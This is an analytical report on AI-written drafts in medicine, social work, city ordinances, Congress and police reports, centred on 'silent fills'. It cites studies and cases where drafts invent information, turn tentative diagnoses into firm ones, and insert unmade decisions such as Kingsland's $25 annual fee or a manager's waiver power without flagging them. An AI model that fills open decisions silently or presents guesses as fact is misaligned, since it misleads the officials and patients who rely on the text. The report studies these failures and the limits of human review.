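Anthropic advises users to tell Claude at the start how they want it to work, for example by asking it to state what it is uncertain about. Users gave such instructions in only 30% of the conversations. For a policy, it would probably be more useful to ask for a list of the choices Claude made that the user did not.

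### Advice where a physician would have asked

Physicians often can't answer a patient's message until they know more. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a July 2026 article about research at the college, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

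The draft's advice may be true of the drug, but it is a silent fill because it presents the drug as the cause of the nausea before the physician had decided whether it was. If the physician had sent it, the patient would have had no reason to think that her doctor had skipped that question.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Dartmouth's article, uses about 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians at a rural health system. The team generated the AI drafts afterward, and the hospital network did not use the models for live messages, although the article reads as if those clinicians had been editing AI drafts in their daily work. The team trained models on 144,000 of the exchanges and tested them on 700 other messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

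For each test message, the team compared the AI drafts with a clinician's reply. The table shows how often each kind of content appeared.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models with minimal instructions | Models told what good replies contain | Models trained on past replies | Models trained on better and worse replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 2% | 29% |
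| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 2% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 23% | 28% |
| A plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 79% | 26% | 31% |

With minimal instructions, the models' drafts almost never included questions about symptoms and usually proposed a plan. When the instructions described what good replies contain, including questions, the drafts included questions much more often but still gave assessments and plans at about the same rate. Many patients would therefore have received a question together with an assessment or plan that depended on their answer. After training on ordinary past replies, the drafts contained fewer plans and hardly any questions. The models came closest to the clinicians after training on pairs of better and worse replies that the team had prepared with each kind of content in mind.

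The clinicians' figures may be higher than they would be in ordinary practice. Paid clinicians wrote 400 of the 700 replies for the study, without the usual time pressure and with guidance that included asking about symptoms and medication. Busy clinicians may ask less often, which could be why the models trained on their past replies asked so little.

The models in the table are also small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The team tested three larger models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 100 partly synthetic messages and scored from 0 to 1 how well the kinds of content in their replies matched those in a clinician's reply. The models averaged 0.53 with minimal instructions and 0.62 with instructions that described what good replies contain. Clinicians' replies also matched each other at 0.62, so better models with better instructions may have much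 less of this problem.

Clinicians often disagreed about what to write. Three of them answered the same 40 messages, and using one clinician's reply as the draft for another would save an estimated 24% of the editing, compared with 25% to 26% for the best AI drafts. The clinicians agreed especially little about when to include a treatment plan, with a matching score of only 0.07. The models with minimal instructions included a plan most of the time, even though that decision depends heavily on which clinician is answering.

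*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) examined 201 draft replies to real messages at an academic medical center in Ohio. Epic's tool wrote the drafts with GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Two physicians judged the drafts on a spreadsheet, and nobody sent them to patients.

The physicians found faults in how 60 of the drafts (30%) gathered information. Lee and colleagues used this category for redundant or misplaced questions, which is a different problem from the one in the Dartmouth study. Silent fills are more likely to be among the 39 drafts (19%) with inappropriate or premature next steps. One of these drafts agreed to a patient's request for a specific blood test, although the physicians thought the patient needed more evaluation first. A model can therefore ask many questions and still omit the important one, so counting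 questions is a crude way to measure whether it leaves decisions open.

### Low use of drafts in live pilots

Clinicians mostly ignored AI drafts when hospitals made them available for real messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, seven of them in live record systems. In three of those seven pilots, clinicians started from the AI draft 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the time. Use in one pilot later rose to 35.8%, after the hospital revised the model's instructions and added nurses to the group. Clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts in that pilot with little or no editing.

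*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, likewise describes low adoption and a "near-universal need for clinician edits". In the Ohio pilot that preceded the study of 201 drafts, two of the six physicians withdrew early. The others all voted against adopting the tool, partly because reviewing the drafts took extra mental effort.

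These results may differ from those of the simulation in which primary care physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts because the simulation gave them a draft for every message. In a live system, a clinician can start from a blank reply, and the errors in the unused draft then don't reach the patient through that reply. If clinicians used a fifth of the drafts at random and missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty ones they used, about 13% of all faulty drafts would reach patients uncorrected, compared with 67% if they used every draft.

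Clinicians probably avoid drafts that are obviously bad, but a draft that presents an urgent illness as routine can look usable. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the two physicians would have used at least part of more than half the drafts, although 73% had some fault.

The editing figures also don't show that clinicians caught the errors in the drafts. If the 17.5% and the 2.6% are both shares of all drafts in that pilot, about one in seven of the drafts that clinicians used went out almost unchanged. Clinicians edited the rest, but they may have left errors in place, as happened in the simulation. None of the measures that Hu and colleagues list for the live pilots counts errors in the replies patients received.

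AI drafts did not clearly save time either. Two pilots found no change in how long clinicians took to reply, and in one of them clinicians spent longer reading. They may have been checking the drafts carefully, or the drafts may have given them more text to read. Still, clinicians in some pilots reported lower mental workload and less exhaustion from work, which is a benefit even if drafting saves no time.

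Because physicians use few AI drafts, patients have some protection from bad ones, but that protection would shrink if the drafts improved. Tim Burdick, a family physician and coauthor of the Dartmouth study, guesses that AI drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. Physicians would then probably start from many more drafts, and patients would depend more on how well physicians review them.

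### Errors in ambient scribes' notes

A clinician who uses an ambient scribe has already chosen to start from an AI draft. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They reported these faults in the 356 drafts they rated:

| Fault | Share of drafts |
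|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something from the conversation by mistake | 9.3% |
| Could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 1.1% |

In 19 of the drafts (5.3%), the physicians found an error they thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. The instruction "increase dose if symptoms improve" contradicted the treatment plan, but the physician rated this error as less serious. The aspirin line comes close to a silent fill because it adds a treatment decision that nobody had made. It is worse than an ordinary gap in a policy because the patient or another clinician could act on it the same day.

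The physicians rated drafts from their own visits, usually within a few hours. This made them well placed to find unmade decisions, because they knew what they had decided. But if they had forgotten part of the conversation, they would not have noticed that it was missing from the draft. Nobody compared the drafts with recordings, and the physicians rated fewer than the 20 drafts each that the project had requested. Another pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, also relied on providers to audit their own notes and report problems. The providers considered the scribe safe as long as they examined every note before submitting it.

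Some published error rates are much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an experimental evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes. The rate was 1.47% for invented statements and 3.45% for omissions. Of the invented statements, 44% could affect diagnosis or treatment.

These rates appear to be shares of sentences, whereas the Davis pilot counted notes, so they don't necessarily conflict with its 11.5%. If a note has 20 sentences, each with an independent 1.47% chance of being invented, the chance that it contains at least one invented sentence is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. A vendor that advertises an error rate of 1.5% and a hospital that finds inventions in a tenth of its notes could therefore be describing equally good software.

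### What clinicians change in the notes

The scribe's vendor recorded edits for 960 of the Davis notes. Physicians typically changed 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. They were not necessarily careless, because they found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, a much larger share than they left unedited.

The amount of editing also depends heavily on the person. In the pilot, individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the drafts' everyday and medical terms. Most (84.5%) made moderate changes, while 13.5% changed so much that they had probably restructured whole drafts. To tell whether a clinician has stopped checking drafts, a hospital would therefore do better to compare their editing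 with their own past editing than with the average.

Much of the editing concerns medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analyzed 713 edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 40% involved tests, procedures and related orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one category. In one case, the AI scribe had written that a patient took "one pump" of an epilepsy drug twice a day, and the clinician changed "one pump" to 500 mg. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited and examined only their changes, so it can't show which errors they missed.

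A change in certainty can be as important as a wrong dose. If a physician says that a patient may have a disc herniation and the draft records it as a diagnosis, a question the physician left open appears settled. Only 4% of the 713 edits changed how certain a statement was, but clinicians describe this as a recurring problem. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians at Irvine explained why they edit. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another found that the draft presents a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician says aloud that the tests are meant to confirm it.

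Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 pairs of AI-drafted and final note sections. They counted hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe", in passages that clinicians had reworded. Clinicians added hedging terms to passages that had none in 4,803 sections, and removed all hedging terms from passages in 3,135. The most common substitution replaced "likely" with "possibly".

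The increase in hedging terms is weak evidence that the drafts were too certain, because the clinicians' wording was also longer. The study's averages work out to about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words in the text that clinicians replaced and about 3.0 in the text they wrote instead, so most of the increase could come from the additional words. The list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt. The interviews are better evidence that scribes turn tentative diagnoses into firm ones, though they can't show how often this happens.

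### Editing time and months of use

Clinicians do not seem to spend less time revising AI drafts than their own text. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes that the same clinicians in 14 emergency departments produced with and without an AI scribe. They typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe, but the typical difference in editing time was only about ten seconds, with an uncertainty range from one minute less to a minute and a half more.

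Editing time in this study excludes the time clinicians spent composing their own first drafts. They therefore spent about as long revising a draft they had never seen as one they had just written. An unfamiliar note should take longer to check, so equal time might mean they checked less thoroughly. But the timer excluded any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it would have missed some of the time a clinician spent reading carefully.

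It is still unclear whether clinicians edit less as they get used to an AI scribe. The Davis team recommends that hospitals monitor how many notes clinicians edit heavily or leave unedited, to catch changes in vigilance early. This is sensible, but editing could also fall because the software has improved or because clinicians have learned to work with it.

Several of the clinicians interviewed at Irvine now say which arm a rash is on when a patient points to it. Some summarize the visit aloud at the end or talk through the plan for each problem. Clinicians who do this make more of the decisions before the scribe writes anything, so the draft may contain fewer guesses and need fewer edits. But fewer edits could also mean that clinicians are checking the drafts less carefully. To tell the difference, a hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, once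 soon after introducing the scribe and again a year later.

### Social workers' records

Social workers have also adopted AI transcription tools quickly. In the United Kingdom, 85 local authorities use them in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. The tools help social workers record conversations with people in care and decisions about them. Parker (2026) writes in the institute's *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with those people, but that unreviewed output could have serious consequences.

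The institute's study covered 39 social workers and 17 local authorities. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that many social workers welcomed the time they saved, but the institute considered current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". CARE mentions reports of false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. These invented warnings could lead to decisions about someone's care. There is no count of how often they appeared.

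According to a passage from the study in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the social workers accepted full responsibility for what the AI tools produced, but they differed widely in how reliable they thought the tools were and in what they understood by a "human in the loop". Approving a record might mean checking every line to one social worker and looking for obvious mistakes to another.

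## AI-drafted laws and policies: what happened in reported cases

Governments rarely publish the prompts they used to draft a law with AI, so outsiders usually see only the finished text. The main exception is Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, where the city manager released his entire ChatGPT history to a reporter.

### A city manager's chat history

In the fall of 2026, Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that had helped produce laws. Some governments refused, citing legal privilege, a handful sent screenshots, and many were still searching when his article, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026), appeared. The article describes the sessions sent by Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, who turned over all 1,974 from his free chatbot account, covering November 2023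 to September 2026.

Kingsland has a small staff, and Spell often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. At first he used ChatGPT mostly for routine tasks such as revising emails, according to Guillaud's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?*. His use grew from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several sessions almost every weekday by the spring of 2025. By then he was also using it to draft rules on zoning exceptions, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers.

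Some of these documents took very little work. In April 2024, ChatGPT wrote a policy on the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, a federal law that requires employers to accommodate pregnancy, in about 15 seconds. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that for a policy on Title VI, the federal ban on discrimination in publicly funded programs, Spell gave ChatGPT little more instruction than to write one for the City of Kingsland. The city adopted that policy four days later, changing only the contact details, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

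These two policies are probably the easiest to defend. Federal law determines much of what they have to achieve, and a small city can reasonably accept standard wording for the rest. But even a standard anti-discrimination policy has to specify a few local details, such as who investigates a complaint and how quickly. Only the contact details were clearly not standard text.

### The data center ordinance

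In late 2025, Spell heard talk of a possible data center in Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He wanted rules addressing residents' likely concerns about energy, water and the environment, and he found a set proposed by DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. On December 23 he gave ChatGPT the text and the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Within minutes, Spell also accepted its suggestions for further changes and, by Guillaud's account, added nothing of his own.

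The city council passed the ordinance 3–0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. ChatGPT had written most of it, including the preamble, the water and noise standards, and the rules for testing generators. Before the vote, one council member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work." Nobody had told the council that AI was involved, according to the AI Governance Institute.

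DeKalb had not finished deciding on its own rules. A staff report by DeKalb County (2026) records the votes of five community councils that make recommendations on such proposals. In August 2025, two voted against the proposal and three voted to defer it. One council discussed noise, whether to keep data centers away from homes, and how to simplify the rules for calculating distances. In October, four of the five voted to defer the proposal, one of them because it had no final draft to review. The county was still working on the text in late January 2026, a month after Spell copied it. Kingsland therefore enacted rules that people in DeKalb were still arguing about.

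Spell almost certainly took three of the numbers in Kingsland's ordinance from DeKalb County, not from ChatGPT, much as a merger lawyer reuses a clause from an earlier deal. The ordinance requires major data centers to be at least 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet in some cases, and to have a 100-foot buffer next to non-industrial land, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* contains the same three figures and allows the 300-foot distance where a major road runs along the boundary.

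The ordinance's zoning limits may have the same origin. They restrict data centers of more than 100,000 square feet to light industrial and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, Hampton (2026) reports in *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'*. DeKalb has two kinds of industrial district. If ChatGPT replaced their names with generic ones, it could easily have produced a district that Kingsland lacks. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI text without checking it or adapting it to local conditions.

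The ordinance also requires data centers to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water instead of constantly drawing more, but it lets the city manager waive this requirement. A waiver may make sense, for example if a different design uses little water. But the clause gives one official control over one of the ordinance's main protections. It was up to the council to decide whether the manager should have that power, and a member who read the clause quickly could have mistaken it for routine administration.

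Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April, Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group, and learned that the city had not held a public hearing. Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions, although Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to Floore, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

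Tovey dropped the request after the commander of a nearby naval submarine base urged the city to hold off. Spell apologized in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days to consult residents and consider changes. Spell also recommended a moratorium on data centers, according to The Current GA's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026). Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026) reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

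### The backflow ordinance

Backflow is water running the wrong way through pipes, which can contaminate a water supply. In October 2025, Spell used a simple prompt to ask ChatGPT for rules on backflow. ChatGPT wrote a first draft and offered to turn it into a fully formatted ordinance with definitions and a transition plan, and Spell replied "yes" 40 seconds later.

ChatGPT produced the ordinance and suggested a companion resolution to set fees, inspection schedules and testing deadlines. Spell agreed to that too, and then to a guide for city staff and water customers. The session lasted about three minutes. Two weeks later, the city approved the package almost unchanged.

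ChatGPT's questions in this session were about which document to write next. When Spell said "yes" to a fee resolution, he authorized a document containing amounts he hadn't chosen. It would have been more useful to ask him how much the registration fee should be and how often people should pay it, though he might have had to call the water superintendent to find out. When Hsieh later asked the superintendent about the $25 annual registration fee in the package, the superintendent said it should have been a one-time charge. Over ten years, a customer would pay $250 instead of $25.

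Hsieh argues that offers like these gave ChatGPT more influence over the city's rules. In April 2025 ChatGPT began ending more than half of its replies to Spell with a specific next step, and for the first few months nearly all its replies ended with some version of "Would you like…". The backflow session shows how a user can end up with a complete set of regulations by accepting one offer after another. But Spell did not accept every offer, and he was already requesting whole policies with minimal prompts a year before the change. It is therefore unclear from his history how many of these documents he would have requested without the offers.

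### Who could explain the rules

Some of the choices in these texts came from ChatGPT and others probably came from DeKalb. The table lists several of these choices, along with a rule from a tiny-house ordinance that Spell asked ChatGPT to draft in March 2025.

| Open decision | What the text provided | Who could explain it later |
|---|---|---|
| The registration fee for the backflow program | $25 every year | The water superintendent, who said it should be a one-time charge |
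| Another water fee | A charge | Not the superintendent, who did not recognize it |
| How far data centers must be from residential zoning | 500 feet, or 300 in some cases | Probably DeKalb's planners, whose draft has the same figures |
| Which zones allow major data centers | Light and heavy industrial | Possibly DeKalb's planners, since Kingsland has no heavy industrial district |
| Who can waive the cooling requirement | The city manager | The council members, if they noticed the clause |
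| How far tiny houses must be from their neighbors | About 150 meters | Unclear. A planning official from another county pointed out that the rule could refer to the nearest house or to the property line |

In the tiny house case, Spell had told ChatGPT that the rules should limit the effect on existing neighborhoods and keep the development attractive. Those goals are policy decisions, but they don't determine a distance, so ChatGPT supplied one. A planner who has to apply the rule can't ask its author whether to measure to the house or to the property line.

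Hsieh also asked Spell what certain terms in another council resolution referred to. According to Guillaud, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where they came from. A chatbot would answer that question, but it would generate a new explanation, which might not be the reason the terms are there. The original chat at least shows what Spell asked for, so it is a better place for an official to check whether a person chose a provision.

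### Human review and human mistakes

Spell defends the city's use of ChatGPT by saying that it isn't running the city. He told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's document as is if it meets the city's needs, which is reasonable in principle.

The three minutes cover only the drafting, and people may have read the documents afterward, so the short sessions are weaker evidence that human oversight failed than the AI Governance Institute suggests. The city had two weeks to review the backflow package and about eleven weeks to review the data center ordinance. The fees are better evidence of a problem. If staff did review the backflow package, they let through one fee that the superintendent later called a mistake and another that the superintendent did not recognize.

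The Institute recommends requiring a reviewer to make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before an organization approves an AI draft. This rule would create a record, but the record would not show that anyone had considered the choices in the draft. The physicians edited faulty patient messages without fixing the errors, and in Kingsland, replacing the contact details in the Title VI policy would have satisfied the rule.

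City officials, rather than ChatGPT, were responsible for several of the failures in Kingsland. They put the data center ordinance to a vote without a hearing and did not tell the council who had written it. The missing hearing would have been a problem even if ChatGPT had written a perfect ordinance. Governments also miss such steps without AI. GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025), which mentions no use of AI, reports that Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded its data center rules in November 2025 because it had not announced the change far enough in advance.

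A city attorney asked to draft a zoning ordinance would probably have mentioned the hearing, and might have asked what "heavy industrial" meant. Spell could get a competent-looking ordinance without an attorney, so he missed the questions an attorney might have asked.

A chatbot can help with those questions if the user asks for them. In Everett, Washington, a city employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked ChatGPT, "What are policy questions the city should consider?", according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). The answer may have missed something important, but the employee asked for a list of open decisions, whereas Spell asked for documents in which ChatGPT had already made those decisions.

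A council can also vote on a real decision without knowing that AI wrote the text. In 2023 the council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that Councilman Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT to write it, submitted the text unchanged and revealed its origin only after it passed. Keeping that from colleagues was questionable, but an elected official had chosen the main policy and the other members could see what they were voting for. By contrast, apparently no official had chosen the fee in Kingsland's backflow package, though it was a substantive choice.

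### AI-drafted bills in Congress

Most bills in the US House of Representatives pass through the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) reports that these lawyers are struggling with a flood of AI-generated proposals, many full of errors. Its reporter interviewed eight current and former officials who had dealt with the office.

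AI-generated bills reportedly contain wrong terms and incorrect citations and miss small but important details, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* reports that one person Politico interviewed said outside groups are using Claude or ChatGPT to write legislative language, and that the office spends more time fixing these drafts than it would writing a bill from scratch.

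Part of the extra work is presumably correcting terms and citations, but details that a chatbot filled in without flagging them could add to it. If a member asks for a bill that makes airlines refund passengers faster, the lawyer knows what the member has decided and can ask about the deadline. If the member instead sends a complete bill with a 14-day deadline, the lawyer can't tell whether the member or a chatbot chose it. The lawyer still has to ask, and also has to check the rest of the draft for similar choices.

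None of the officials appears to have timed the work, so the claim that fixing takes longer is an informed impression. Drafting lawyers also remember bad drafts better than ones that needed few changes, and may not know that AI helped with some of the good ones. But they do both tasks, so they can compare them better than most people can.

Warren Burke, who leads the office, testified that requests for legislation in 2025 were up 72% from two years earlier, but nobody has shown that AI caused the increase. Members could have asked for more bills for political reasons, and a request that came with an AI draft might otherwise have come as a short description. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) also describes the current strain as part of a much longer decline in Congress's ability to make policy through its own institutions.

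Leftover text sometimes reveals that a chatbot was involved. Wilkins reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's proposed language for the annual defense bill included advice from Claude that had accidentally ended up in the public record. Readers can easily spot this kind of mistake. Deleting the advice would make the document look better, but readers still wouldn't know which of the remaining provisions Luna or her staff had chosen.

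When a House member submits a poor AI draft, a specialist may spend hours repairing it before anyone votes. Kingsland lacked this safeguard. The person who requested the draft there was also doing much of the work of a city attorney, so fewer people could check the chatbot's text before it reached the council.

### Invented citations and unmade choices

South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy after people discovered that it cited sources that did not exist. A reviewer can find this kind of fault by searching for each source, without asking a minister what the policy is supposed to achieve.

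Some of the faults in Kingsland's rules were much harder to find than others. Anyone could have found the missing zoning district by comparing the ordinance with the city code. A reviewer who tried to apply the tiny house rule to a real piece of land could have noticed that there were two ways to measure the distance. The annual fee looked normal, so a reviewer would have had to ask the superintendent about it.

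The manager's power to waive the cooling requirement is even harder to catch, because there is no error to find. The clause could be lawful, clear and sensible. To learn whether the AI had filled a gap without saying so, someone would have to ask the council members whether they meant to give the manager that power.

The same distinction matters for private employers. WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety agency in New Brunswick, Canada, warned in 2026 about safety policies written by AI. A policy might cite the correct regulations and require a supervisor to shut down a jammed machine, even though no supervisor works the night shift. Or it might allow workers to clear the jam themselves after a short training course. Anyone who compares the policy with the staff schedule will see the first problem. In the second case, an employer who adopts the policy is deciding how much risk to accept and what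 training is enough, and may not realize it.

### Why the cases give no rate

The Kingsland records are unusually good evidence of how silent fills become law. They include the prompt, the draft and the time between an offer and its acceptance, and Hsieh could compare these with what the city adopted. Most research on AI drafts lacks at least one of these pieces. But Hsieh obtained a complete history from only one of more than 120 governments, so the records can't show how common the problem is.

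Spell may use AI more than most city managers, or he may just be more willing to share his history. His free account also gave him limited access to OpenAI's most advanced models. Broader surveys don't show how typical his use is. According to a Gallup survey that Transformer cites, more than 40% of US public sector employees used AI tools for work in 2025, but that includes people who only used them to polish an email.

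Cases also become known for reasons that have little to do with how many choices the AI made. Kingsland's data center ordinance drew attention because a businessman wanted to rezone nearly 700 acres soon after it passed. The backflow package was less controversial, and its fees became known because a reporter asked the superintendent about them roughly a year later. Other cities may have many similar fees that nobody has asked about. Managers may also have corrected wrong fees in many drafts, which would not make the news either.

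It is also unclear how much worse AI has made the problem. Small cities copied ordinances from larger ones long before ChatGPT, and Spell could have copied DeKalb's distances by hand. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would need to sample ordinances from before and after cities adopted it and ask the officials involved who chose each fee, distance or waiver. Many of the officials who worked on the older ordinances will have retired or forgotten.

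## Drafts that leave blanks on purpose: police reports, dictation and required fields

ChatGPT put a $25 annual fee into Kingsland's backflow rules without marking it as a guess. If the draft had read "[INSERT registration fee and how often customers pay it]", Spell would have had a reason to call the water superintendent before the city approved the package. Some police software leaves bracketed instructions like this in its drafts. Medical typists and hospital record systems used deliberate blanks long before AI, so there is some older evidence about what people do with them.

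### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). In April 2024 it introduced Draft One, which turns the sound from an officer's camera into a written account of the incident. The software doesn't analyze the picture. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the current procedure:

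1. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft five minutes later.
2. The officer selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest. By default, Draft One won't write reports on felonies or arrests, but a police department can change this setting.
3. The software suggests details that the officer might want to add, based on the transcript. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
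4. A language model writes the narrative, normally in the first person. Where the audio did not provide necessary information, the model leaves a bracketed instruction that begins with "INSERT".
5. The officer edits the draft. If any bracketed instruction is still there when the officer tries to submit the report, an error message appears.
6. The officer types their name below a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The report then goes to a supervisor.

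Outsiders don't know exactly what makes the model leave a gap. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes an Axon executive who described a "law enforcement layer" of instructions on what a good report contains and when to prompt the officer for more. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that Axon should publish these instructions. He also quotes Axon executives as saying that most departments then using Draft One used it for all incidents, so many had evidently turned off the limit on felonies and arrests.

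### Gaps for facts and gaps for reasons

Axon published a sample draft with its own study of the software, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. The draft describes an officer stopping a driver for speeding in a school zone and letting him go with a warning. It has about 250 words, including seven bracketed instructions.

| What the officer has to insert | What is missing | Could the honest answer be "nothing"? |
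|---|---|---|
| "method of speed determination" | A fact, such as the use of radar | No |
| "observation of driver's license condition or any anomalies" | An observation | Yes |
| "any checks or verifications performed on the license" | A fact | No, because the draft mentions "a brief check" |
| "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation" | The officer's reason | No |
| "any final instructions or safety advice given to the driver" | A fact | Yes, because the draft already includes advice to slow down |
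| "any additional actions taken after the warning was given" | A fact | Yes |
| "conclusion and any steps completed after the body camera footage ended" | Facts | Yes |

The instruction about the warning is the most interesting one. The officer had discretion to give a warning or a citation. He has already made that decision, but only he can explain it, because the recording shows what he did and not why. A model could easily have written that he gave a warning because the driver was polite and hadn't known the speed limit. That reason would fit the rest of the draft, and a later reader couldn't tell that the officer had never given it.

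Stanley describes law professor Andrew Ferguson's argument that officers should have to write such reasons themselves. Having to justify a stop or a search in writing reminds officers of the limits on their power, and their supervisors can check whether they understand those limits. A blank in an AI draft can preserve this part of the work if the officer fills it in thoughtfully.

An officer could honestly leave four of the seven gaps empty, though, and the last two overlap. An officer who correctly deletes those four gets used to deleting bracketed text and may then also delete the gap about the warning.

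The gaps also don't mark where the model has interpreted the audio. The sample includes the sentence "The driver acknowledged the infraction" without a bracket or a note. The driver may have admitted to speeding, or he may only have said "yeah" while the officer was talking. EFF, a digital rights organization, asks whether Draft One might turn that kind of "yeah" into an agreement or a confession. If it did, nothing in the draft would mark the sentence as an interpretation, and an officer might even trust it more because the visible gaps elsewhere make the draft look careful.

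### Filling a gap or deleting it

Axon has described the rule for these gaps in two ways. On its website, it tells customers that officers must fill in the blanks and provide key information before they can copy or submit the text. The launch announcement, in Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024), says that officers must edit each placeholder "by either adding more information or removing the placeholder". EFF likewise reports that officers can quickly delete the placeholders.

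The manual supports the second description. Clicking anywhere in a bracketed instruction selects all of it, so officers can easily replace it and presumably delete it just as easily. The error message therefore keeps officers from forgetting a gap, but they can still choose to ignore it.

Departments can also require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft before submitting it. Deleting a bracketed instruction doesn't count toward this minimum, but writing something in its place does. This sensibly rewards answers, but deleting or moving other words also counts, which weakens the incentive.

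In the sample draft, a 10% minimum would be about 25 words. An officer could delete all seven instructions, which wouldn't count toward the minimum, then remove the closing sentence about the driver thanking him and move another sentence. That should be enough to submit the report without saying how he measured the speed or why he gave a warning. He could also write "officer discretion" as the reason, which would remove the bracket and add to the word count without explaining the warning.

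Another optional safeguard inserts absurd sentences that the officer must remove, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use it, according to Stanley. Where agencies do use it, removing the sentences mainly shows that somebody skimmed the draft. Real errors can be just as obvious. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that an AI draft in Heber City, Utah, claimed an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An officer who catches such obvious errors could still miss an unsupported statement that a driver admitted to speeding.

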